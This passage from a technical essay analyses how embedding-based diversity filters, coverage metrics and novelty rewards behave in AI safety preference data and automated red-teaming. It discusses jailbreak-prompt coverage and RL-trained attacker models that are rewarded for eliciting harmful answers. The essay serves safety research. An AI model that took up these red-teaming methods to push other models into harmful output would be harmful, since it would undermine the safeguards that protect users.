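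But the guarantee is only that the activations differ somewhere, and a program still has to choose a layer, a token position and a way of measuring distance. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. The straight-line distance between prompts' vectors generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens, mostly because the vectors got longer. Differences of topic became visible only with centred cosine similarity, which subtracts the average vector before comparing directions.

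Centring can matter when embeddings share a large common component. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two embeddings is then 100/101, or about 0.99, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would keep one example and delete the rest, even though their individual parts have nothing in common. Subtracting the mean from a large collection of such embeddings reduces the cosines to about 0. A threshold borrowed from a contrastively trained encoder can therefore fail badly on a model's own embeddings.

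### Nearby vectors can produce different behaviour

Even with a sensible measure of distance, a model's behaviour can change sharply between two nearby vectors. The last layer's vector h at the final token determines the probabilities of the next token. For two candidate tokens, such as the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer, the log-odds are

log [ P(refuse) / P(answer) ] = (w₁ − w₂) · h,

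where w₁ and w₂ are the model's output vectors for the two words. Suppose h has length 100, w₁ − w₂ has length 1, and the log-odds are −1. If these are the only plausible words, the model refuses 27 percent of the time. Now move h by 2 in the direction of w₁ − w₂. The log-odds become +1 and the refusal rate rises to 73 percent, yet the cosine between the old vector and the new one is 0.9998.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a model that judges whether two questions are equivalent. Changing "How" to "Htow" doesn't affect the verdict, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reverses it. In the paper's diagram, both altered versions are near the original, but only the second is across the boundary between the two verdicts. A red-teamer would want to find that second prompt, but a novelty reward based on distance would be small for it.

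An embedding taken from a single token position can also miss differences in how the model will respond. Two prompts with the same last-layer vector at their final token give the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. The probabilities can still differ from the second token onward, because at each step a transformer draws on the vectors of all earlier positions, in every layer. Casper and colleagues used the last-layer vector at the final token, which may be a poor summary of the request because it serves to predict the first word of the answer, and chatbots begin many unrelated answers with the same word.

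### When the model makes the same mistake as the filter

Filtering can also fail when the model being tested wrongly treats two inputs as alike. Its embeddings of those inputs are then close together, so the filter marks one as redundant because of the model's mistake.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, called this erroneous agreement and built a program, MultiMon, to search for it. If a system gives the same output for two inputs that mean different things, at least one output must be wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. They studied CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to encode prompts, so two prompts with almost the same CLIP embedding tend to produce the same picture.

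MultiMon works in three steps:

1. It compares all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions or similar text. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those whose similarity is below 0.7 according to a separate encoder, DistilRoBERTa.
2. A language model reads these pairs and describes the general patterns behind them, such as a failure to distinguish "a few" from "many".
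3. A language model writes new pairs from each description. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, a level at which the resulting images tend to look the same.

With GPT-4 in the second step, MultiMon found 14 systematic failures, including negation, spatial relations, numbers and who does what to whom. For 12 of the 14, at least half of the new pairs succeeded. Tong and colleagues then hand-checked images from five generators, all from 2023 or earlier. The generators made errors on 80.0 percent of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5 percent of a baseline's pairs.

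Language models needed the pairs from the first step to identify most of CLIP's failures. When they had to guess without seeing those pairs, they named only 2 of the 14 failures, and their descriptions led to successful pairs just 29.3 percent of the time.

A diversity filter that used CLIP's embeddings would probably have discarded this evidence. Tong and colleagues did not run such a filter, so this is an inference from their method. MultiMon counts a pair as a success when its CLIP similarity exceeds 0.88, and a filter with that threshold would delete one member of the pair. A novelty reward of 1 minus the similarity would be less than 0.12 for the second sentence in the pair.

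The same inference applies to images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected "CLIP-blind pairs", images with a similarity above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) built a benchmark from pairs of images that look alike but require different answers. The pairs' CLIP similarity of 0.95 was a sign of quality, because the benchmark tests whether a model notices when one image replaces the other. A general-purpose deduplication tool with a CLIP threshold slightly below 0.95 would remove one image from many of those pairs.

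MultiMon passes over any mistake that DistilRoBERTa shares with CLIP, so an empty result would be weak evidence that CLIP confuses nothing.

### Does the model still have the information?

One reply is that high cosine similarity between two embeddings doesn't prove that the encoder lost the difference between the examples. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this with pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that uses the same CLIP image encoder with the same weights. CLIP matches a single vector for the whole image to a caption by cosine similarity, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image.

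| How the system represents the image | Single images correct | Both images in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one vector for the whole image | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, all patch vectors | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, cheaper retraining, all patch vectors | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, cheaper retraining, one vector for the whole image | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 turned into an encoder, with a question in the prompt | 97.1% | 95.1% |
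| The same encoder, without the question | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

CLIP's scores match the pattern that erroneous agreement produces in a benchmark. A system that picks the same caption for both images in a pair gets exactly one right, so it scores 50 percent on single images and 0 percent on pairs. LLaVA-1.5's success shows that the patch vectors contained the missing detail, and the middle rows show that it loses most of its advantage when it receives only the vector for the whole image.

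This weakens the claim that CLIP's encoder does not capture such differences. But a filter that uses CLIP's single vectors would still merge the left and right versions, even when the model being tested is LLaVA-1.5, which can distinguish them. Closeness in a pooled embedding is therefore an unreliable sign of erroneous agreement in a larger system built on that encoder.

The last two comparisons in the table suggest a remedy. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that, like CLIP, produces one vector and compares it by cosine. It separated the pairs almost perfectly when the prompt included a question about the image, but not at all without the question. A developer might be able to apply this to safety data by embedding each instruction together with a question, such as whether it permits the action. Li and colleagues tested only images and captions, so the approach would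 need to be tested separately on safety data.

Even a single vector can contain a difference that the cosine doesn't reveal, as Kadadekar's results with safety labels showed. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect an object with an unusual combination of colour and shape. The classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate in scenes of up to 35 objects. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* disputes that the spread of cosine similarities is a reliable sign of a defect in how CLIP compares images. Both papers object to diagnosing an encoder from its cosines, but their objections don't help a diversity filter, because it uses only the cosines.

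### Distinct vectors can still be too close

For language models, the reply can be made stronger. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard left-to-right transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights land on it with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent, run for any finite number of steps, also has probability zero of moving randomly drawn weights onto the thin set.

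Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. Among 100,000 prompts, which give about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same vector. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They also recovered prompts word for word from the vectors at all positions in one layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

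A filter, though, merges two examples unless their vectors are far enough apart. If its threshold is a cosine of 0.95, it merges vectors of length 1 that are closer than √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. The collision test counted vectors as distinct at a distance of one millionth. The theorem guarantees that the distance is not zero, but sets no minimum.

Two inputs can also have vectors too close for the model itself to tell them apart. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that, under certain assumptions, the final vectors of a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. In a related test, Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending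 in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. Both models are long out of date and such inputs are unusual, but the results show that a model can confuse two inputs in practice even if, in theory, it gives every input a different vector.

Newer work finds similar crowding in ordinary sentences. *TIDE* (2026) swapped single words in otherwise identical sentences and measured the hidden states of a LLaMA-type model with a billion parameters. For some pairs of words, the states stayed close together through nearly every layer and separated only in the last few. The paper links this to the weak training signal that rare words receive. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with similar tokens often overlapping in LLaMA's deeper layers. Together, the papers give little support for treating any one layer as always the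 safest source of embeddings. Rare words, such as the names of drugs or chemicals, would be worth checking separately.

### Measuring test coverage inside the target

Software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Since 2017, researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks by counting neurons. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is

coverage = (neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold) / (all neurons).

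Other versions divide each neuron's range into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or count neurons that the tests push outside the range seen in training. Testers hope that a test set that exercises more of the network will expose more of its faults.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreak prompts and normal queries produced clearly different neuron coverage. But any new text can activate new neurons, so Ren and colleagues added a control. They began with 5,000 examples that a model classified correctly, then added either altered versions that caused errors or similarly altered versions that did not. In left-to-right models, the measure that counts neurons outside their training range rose by 0.221 with the versions that caused errors and by 0.216 with the harmless versions. Averaged over 33 combinations of measure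 and model type, the versions that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones.

The same measures tracked simple variety much better. In 26 of the 33 combinations, coverage rose as examples became more spread out, and in 30 it rose as categories became more balanced. Much like coverage metrics based on separate encoders, neuron coverage rises with breadth but barely changes with the small edits that flip a decision. Part of the reason may be that Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all tokens in the text. The models they tested, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, are also several years old.

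Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to remove the irrelevant activity. They ran 100 harmful prompts through the target model and used principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the middle-layer activations varied most. A test prompt x then gets a score for each direction vⱼ,

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector and μ is the average for the 100 harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues' six measures count, for example, how many directions the test set activates strongly, how many pairs of directions it activates together, and how many clusters of harmful prompts it reaches.

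They compared these with five neuron-level measures by adding different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests from SorryBench, a safety benchmark. The average changes in coverage for three chat models with about 7 billion parameters were as follows:

| Prompts added | Neuron-level measures | Wei and colleagues' measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Paraphrases of requests already in the set | +7.8% | +1.7% |
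| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% | +7.7% |

Choosing examples to maximize the neuron-level measures would fill a safety test with harmless requests. Wei and colleagues' measures barely rose for harmless requests and rose most for successful jailbreaks, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters more than access to the target's activations.

The design of these measures also reflects a view of what a safety test is for. They deliberately give little credit for paraphrases and harmless requests, but a test of whether refusals survive rewording needs paraphrases, and a test for excessive refusals needs harmless requests. Erroneous agreement is also still possible. If a disguised harmful request produces the same activations as a harmless one, it will get little credit too. The jailbreak results suggest that this did not usually happen in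 these three models, but an average can't rule it out for a particular kind of attack.

### When the target changes during training

Casper and colleagues trained the attacker but kept the target's weights fixed, so distances between the target's embeddings had the same meaning throughout. In systems that train both models together, that meaning shifts because the target's weights change as it learns to resist the attacks.

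Suppose the program stores the embedding of each past attack, and an update to the target rotates every embedding by 30 degrees. The distances between current prompts stay the same. But if the attacker repeats an old prompt word for word, its new embedding has a cosine of 0.87 with the stored one. The copy therefore earns a novelty reward of 0.13, more than many reversed instructions would earn with an unchanged encoder. Real updates change embeddings less uniformly than a rotation, but any comparison between old and new embeddings mixes changes in the prompts with changes in the model.

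The program can avoid this by storing the prompts and embedding them again after each update, but it then has to run the target on the whole history every time. It could also take all embeddings from a frozen copy of the target. This keeps the distances stable, but the copy becomes less like the current target with each update, which weakens the main argument for using the target's own embeddings.

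Safety training may also pull embeddings together, and embedding everything again doesn't solve this. If the target learns to begin its reply to every harmful request with the same refusal, the last-layer vectors that predict the first word are likely to become more alike. Under the injectivity theorem, they will remain distinct through training, but they may not remain far apart. A filter that uses these vectors could then treat a wide range of refused requests as duplicates and delete most of them, including the ones that would reveal a later version's failure to refuse. The same crowding might help an attacker, because a prompt that escapes the refusal would stand out.

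Coverage scores are affected too, because each version of the target is in effect a new encoder. To compare test sets across versions, developers need one fixed encoder, which brings back the mismatch between the encoder and the target.

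## What does embedding-based filtering remove from preference data?

Preference data teaches a model which of two answers to give, so a filter that deletes part of it can change the model's behaviour directly. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Some developers use these examples to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y), and then train a chatbot to earn high scores. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a judge prefers y⁺ with probability

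σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, explain that the chatbot's own probabilities take the place of the score:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

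Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model and β is a constant. In both methods, the training signal comes from the difference between two responses to the same prompt. A filter that uses only the prompts doesn't measure that difference.

### What the filter compares

A preference dataset might contain two examples about resetting a phone's passcode. In one, the user asks about their own phone, and the preferred response gives the steps while the rejected one refuses. In the other, the user asks about an ex-partner's phone, and the preferred response refuses while the rejected one gives the steps. The prompts form a contrast pair, but they share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings might have a cosine similarity of 0.96. A filter that embeds only the prompts and removes duplicates above a threshold of 0.95 would keep whichever example came first and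 delete the other.

A simple reward model shows the problem. Let its preference for helping over refusing be m = w · p, where p is the prompt's embedding, with length 1, and w is a list of weights that all start at 0. If only the own-phone example is left, every update moves w along that prompt's embedding. The two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so when m reaches 3 for the user's own phone, it reaches 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 for the ex-partner's phone. Both values mean about 95 percent confidence in helping. The high cosine that made the filter merge the prompts also makes the model learn to help with the ex-partner's phone.

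With both examples, the updates cancel along the direction that the prompts share, and w grows along the difference between them, so the model can learn to help with one request and refuse the other. At the same step size, this learning starts 25 times more slowly than with a single example because so little of the embedding separates the prompts, which is a reason to collect more such pairs. Real models also adjust their embeddings during training, and most can already refuse some requests, so the calculation shows the direction of the error better than its size.

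Embedding the responses changes the outcome:

| What the filter embeds | What happens to the two phone examples | What else it may merge |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | It merges them | Any prompts with similar wording |
| The prompt and the preferred response | It probably keeps both, since one response gives steps and the other refuses | Different requests followed by the same long refusal |
| The prompt and both responses, averaged | It probably merges them, since both contain a set of steps and a refusal | Any examples that differ mainly in which response won |
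| The preferred response minus the rejected one | It keeps both, since the differences point in opposite directions | Refusals on unrelated subjects |

The last row follows from subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a topic part and a behaviour part. The subtraction removes the shared topic, so a preference for refusing to help with fraud looks the same as a preference for refusing to help with stalking. Filtering on this difference keeps the boundary between helping and refusing but can remove much of the range of subjects on which the model should refuse. Real embeddings do not separate topic from behaviour so neatly, so the boundary would be only partly protected and the range of subjects only partly lost.

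### How SemDeDup decides what to delete

Most large-scale filters follow SemDeDup, described earlier, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) designed for raw training data collected from the web. They embedded images with CLIP. For documents, they used the last layer's vector at the last token from OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. They used 50,000 clusters for 440 million images and 11,000 for their text collection. SemDeDup looks for duplicates only within each cluster, which divides the number of comparisons by the number of clusters if the clusters are equal in size. From each group of items above the similarity threshold, they kept the one least similar to the cluster's centre and deleted the rest.

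Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold to reach a target dataset size, trying values on a tenth of the clusters. Keeping half of the images required a threshold of about 0.88. A CLIP model trained on that half classified 68.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 68.7 percent for a model trained on all the images. Removing images at random lowered accuracy more. So half the data was nearly redundant for that purpose. But a threshold chosen for dataset size does not depend on whether the merged items call for the same behaviour.

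In its original experiments, SemDeDup compared images and ignored their captions, much as a prompt-only filter ignores the responses in preference data. Many of the duplicates it found in text were copies of a template with only a few words changed, such as a place or a name. Deleting those is sensible when a model is learning general facts about language, but safety data often repeats a template on purpose, changing a word that determines whether the model should help.

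The method is still in use, and NVIDIA offers it in its text-curation software. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a web-scale training collection, reports that such filters typically apply a fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.95. It replaces that threshold with a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, to avoid deleting too much near the boundary. But the vote still depends on similarity, and a reversed instruction can score as more similar to the original than a paraphrase does.

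### Which copy survives

Which copy was kept appeared not to matter. When Abbas and colleagues kept the items furthest from the centre, the nearest items or random ones, the ImageNet accuracy of the resulting models varied only from 66.7 to 66.9 percent. Developers can therefore use other criteria to choose which copy to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), for example, kept the highest-resolution copy when it removed about 30 percent of its training videos.

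Average accuracy can hide a change in who appears in the data, however. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, trained CLIP models on the image collection LAION-400M, on a half chosen by SemDeDup, and on a half chosen by their own method. They then tested how well each model recognized people in 52 classes, such as occupations. The gaps below are differences in recall, the share of people in a class whom the model identifies correctly, between two demographic groups:

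| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, counting the top five guesses | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Gender presentation, average gap | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender presentation, largest gap | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest gap | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger people, average gap | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
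| Middle-aged and older people, average gap | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

SemDeDup barely changed overall accuracy, but it widened both gender gaps and the average gap for skin tone, while slightly narrowing the gaps between age groups. In a smaller collection with demographic labels, SemDeDup reduced the share of images showing people outside the majority gender category from 32.9 to 31.9 percent, and FairDeDup reduced it to 32.3 percent. These shifts are small but consistent across ten repetitions.

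FairDeDup keeps SemDeDup's clustering and changes only which image it keeps from each set of duplicates. Users write short descriptions of the groups of people they want represented, and CLIP embeds them. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. FairDeDup tracks how well the images kept so far in each cluster match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the least represented description. The method inherits CLIP's biases, and it cannot balance groups of people that k-means has put in separate clusters.

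These results come from captioned images and older encoders, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about preference data. The general finding, that a deletion rule can shift the balance of a dataset without changing the average score, is more likely to carry over because it depends on the design of the filter. For preference data, a developer could make the rule track how many of the remaining examples favour helping and how many favour refusing.

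Balance alone would not preserve contrast pairs, though. Suppose a collection has 100 contrast pairs and the filter merges each pair into a single example. A rule that balances the remaining examples can keep 50 that favour helping and 50 that favour refusing, but no pair remains complete. If the refusals happen to concern phones and the helpful answers concern cars, the model can satisfy all 100 examples by learning to refuse questions about phones and answer questions about cars. A rule that never merges examples with different preferred behaviour would keep both examples in each pair, but applying it requires a reliable label for that behaviour.

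### The case for filtering

Filtering by similarity does improve general training. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on the Pile, a large text collection from many sources. They grouped similar passages into about 170 million small clusters, kept the passage nearest the centre of each, and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the result. The selected text came to 200 billion tokens, about a fifth of the collection. These are the average scores on 23 language tasks, over three training runs:

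| How they selected the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.92 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose encoder | 52.85 |
| BERT | 53.07 |
| A small version of the target model, averaging its input vectors for each token | 53.13 |
| Gecko, an encoder trained for search | 53.30 |
| The same small model, averaging its last-layer vectors | 53.83 |

Every encoder did better than random selection. The best embeddings came from a 200-million-parameter model with the same design as the target, trained on the same collection. This is some of the most direct evidence for using embeddings close to a model's own. Part of the gain over random selection comes from one task, Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Lambada accounts for about 59 percent of Gecko's gain but only 28 percent of the gain from the small model's last layer, so the small model's lead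 does not depend on Lambada.

Sam and colleagues also looked at passages that their best embeddings placed close together. The passages shared a theme but contained very different information, such as two biographies of government figures from different countries and periods. In general training, deleting one of them does little harm, because the model can learn the same vocabulary and style from other texts. But a preference example may be the only one in the collection that marks a certain boundary, and a filter that compares examples by broad theme could delete it. None of the 23 tasks measured safety.

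### Selection methods for preference pairs

Several methods are designed to select preference examples, often to decide which ones people should label. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) combines two scores. The first is high when an ensemble of preference models makes conflicting predictions about which response is better. The second is high when the prompt's embedding, taken from the last layer of the base language model, lies in a region with few selected prompts. The method needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts and 68 percent fewer on summaries of news articles.

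The second score alone would tend to skip the other half of a contrast pair. The disagreement score could still lead to its selection if the ensemble's predictions for the new prompt were uncertain. Summarization gives little evidence about this, because a slight change to a news article rarely changes which summary is better.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead used the difference between the two responses. Let z be the difference between their vectors just before the reward model's final layer, and let p be the current probability that one response beats the other. Statistical theory gives the information in a batch of comparisons as the matrix

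I = Σ z zᵀ p(1 − p).

The method searches for the batch that maximizes the determinant of this matrix. The determinant grows when the differences point in many directions and when the outcomes are uncertain. In tests of eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, this rule and a closely related one gave the best and most stable results.

The formula has two consequences for contrast pairs. Since z zᵀ is the same for z and −z, two comparisons with opposite differences count as the same direction. That is reasonable before labelling, when nobody knows which response will win. The factor p(1 − p) is more of a problem. In the phone example, the simple reward model wrongly assigns a 95 percent probability that helping is right for the ex-partner's phone. That comparison gets a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an even toss-up, so the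 method is less likely to request the label that would correct the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects from preference data that already has labels. It embeds each response by averaging the last-layer vectors of the model to be trained, then subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. It measures each difference along the main directions of variation in the largest dataset and along directions specific to the other datasets, then chooses a subset whose measurements are large and differ from one another.

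Zhang, Nian and colleagues' formulas square the measurement along each direction, which removes the sign. For examples from the largest dataset, a preference for helping over refusing and the opposite preference therefore get identical measurements if their differences are exact opposites. The selection rule would then treat the two phone examples as redundant, even though subtraction had separated them. The researchers did not test contrast pairs, so how often this happens in practice is unknown. The method could easily be changed to keep the sign.

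Other methods don't measure similarity. Qi and colleagues rank examples by the reward gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The scores come from a model that has already had preference training, and the 10 percent of examples with the smallest gaps are kept. A gap is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. If the model would help with the ex-partner's phone, the example that calls for refusal gets a negative gap and is among the first selected. The method can therefore keep an example that a prompt filter would delete, but it would also keep mislabelled examples, because they have negative gaps too.

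Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, score the quality of every response and favour prompts whose responses are all good and differ little in quality. They first set aside the third of the data with the most variable scores. Training LLaMA-3-8B on the favoured third of the UltraFeedback dataset with the preference-training method SimPO gave a win rate of 25.2 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 4.9 percent for random selection and 17.5 percent for the full dataset. With Mistral-7B and DPO, the favoured third did no better than a random third (6.7 percent against 6.8 percent). This rule is also risky for safety data, because a careful refusal paired with a dangerous answer would probably have widely separated scores, and the rule would set the example aside as too easy.

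Random selection is a stronger baseline than these designs might suggest. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that selects prompts by the model's uncertainty and then response pairs by their reward gap, this time preferring large gaps. They used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and included data on harmlessness. The method gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was preventing occasional collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data with the safety-specific judge Beaver, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while the method left the score almost unchanged. They did not test selection by diversity.

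### Has anyone measured safety after filtering?

Zhang, Nian and colleagues chose 30,000 of 259,000 safety-related preference pairs, or 11.6 percent, and trained two base models on them. They measured attack success rates on four sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, along with truthfulness and toxicity. Training on the selected pairs gave most of the safety gains of training on the full collection. This is good evidence that much safety data is redundant for resisting known kinds of attack.

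The evidence is weaker on the boundary between helping and refusing. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the four attack tests, and neither of the other two tests measures refusals of harmless requests. If selection had removed the examples that teach a model to help people with their own phones, the tests could have failed to detect it.

Qi and colleagues provide a direct comparison with random selection. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2-2B on 10 percent of each of four preference datasets, and measured how often the models scored the better response higher in the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench. One of their baselines, DiverseEvol, selects examples that are as dissimilar as possible:

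| Dataset | Random 10% | Most dissimilar 10% | Smallest reward gaps 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 77.0% | 78.6% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| Skywork | 77.8% | 80.3% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| RLHFlow | 79.1% | 79.6% | 82.2% | 80.8% |

Selecting dissimilar examples beat random selection on three datasets and lost on the fourth, though two of the four differences were smaller than one percentage point. Selecting examples with small reward gaps did better on all four. When Qi and colleagues used the same subsets to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO, the dissimilar examples gave a lower length-adjusted win rate than random ones on three of the four datasets. This is evidence against assuming that a more varied subset is better, but it does not show a loss of safety, because the test measured general helpfulness.

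Neither study reports how many contrast pairs remained after selection or compares behaviour on the two sides of such pairs. The single RewardBench score does not show whether a reward model favours dangerous answers or needless refusals. The claim that diversity filtering erodes the boundary therefore rests on how encoders behave and on calculations like the phone example. A direct test would train the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of a preference dataset, with the same number of examples in each, and measure both kinds of error on new contrast pairs.

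### Preferences that the candidate answers never reveal

Filtering can remove differences between responses but can't add them. If all the responses offered to a judge are alike in some respect, the preference data can't show what people want in that respect, whatever the developer keeps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, their choices can't reveal this disagreement.

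The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models. They used two dimensions from international research on values: traditional versus secular values, and survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People in every country differed widely. The models' English responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

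Developers usually draw candidate responses independently, choosing each token with some randomness. Only 15 percent of sets of four responses drawn this way included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent included at least one that expressed survival values. More randomness did not reliably help. Varied wording, which can spread embeddings apart, therefore does not guarantee varied values.

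Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The figures rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of value.

To see whether this affected learning, they built three versions of a preference dataset with the same prompts. The candidate responses came from one model with ordinary sampling, 21 models with ordinary sampling, or one model with negatively correlated sampling. A judge based on GPT-4o chose whichever response better expressed a given value, and they trained Llama models on those choices. With ordinary sampling, whether from one model or 21, the trained models beat the originals at expressing the value only about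 half the time. With negatively correlated sampling, the three training methods that update a model's weights raised this to about 70 to 90 percent. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, which isolates the effect of the candidates but means that the win rates measure agreement with the judge. The judge matched hand labels 86 percent of the time on one dimension and 78 percent on the other.

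The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. They studied values on which people reasonably differ and did not test refusals, but the same problem could affect safety data. If a model refuses a borderline request in all four candidate responses, the judge has no helpful answer to choose.

Adding responses from more models does not reliably solve the problem. In that experiment, responses from 21 models did little better than responses from one, and *More is Less* (2025) found that mixing sources can harm safety training. It compared mixed pairs, which contained one response from GPT-4o and one from the model being trained, with pairs in which both responses came from the model being trained and were ranked by a reward model. The mixed pairs were easy to tell apart by superficial features such as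 style, and the model learned those features instead of what made a response safe. An embedding-based coverage metric could score the mixed pairs highly because of that difference in style. Having a single model write all the candidates, with an instruction to vary their substance, at least prevents the model being trained from relying on differences between the models that wrote them.

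## What do automated red-teamers do when rewarded for embedding novelty?

A novelty reward trains an attacker model to write new text that an encoder places far from earlier text, whereas filters and coverage metrics apply the encoder's distances to examples that already exist. The attacker can earn this reward by finding new kinds of attack, or by learning which changes of wording move an embedding furthest, whether or not they change the attack.

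### Why attackers repeat themselves

Automated red-teaming often uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it when a grader gives the target model's answer a high score for harm. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* gives two reasons why this produces little variety. Training reinforces the first few prompts that work until the attacker writes almost nothing else, and nothing in the reward favours new prompts.

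Many recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the narrowing is easy to calculate. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one harmful objective, and each prompt gets the learning signal

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the prompt's reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 of 16 prompts succeed, all by presenting the request as part of a story. Each story gets a signal of 1.73, and each of the other twelve prompts gets −0.58. Training makes stories more likely and everything else less likely, including a new approach that failed only on its first try. Once all 16 prompts succeed, every signal is 0, so nothing brings back the lost variety.

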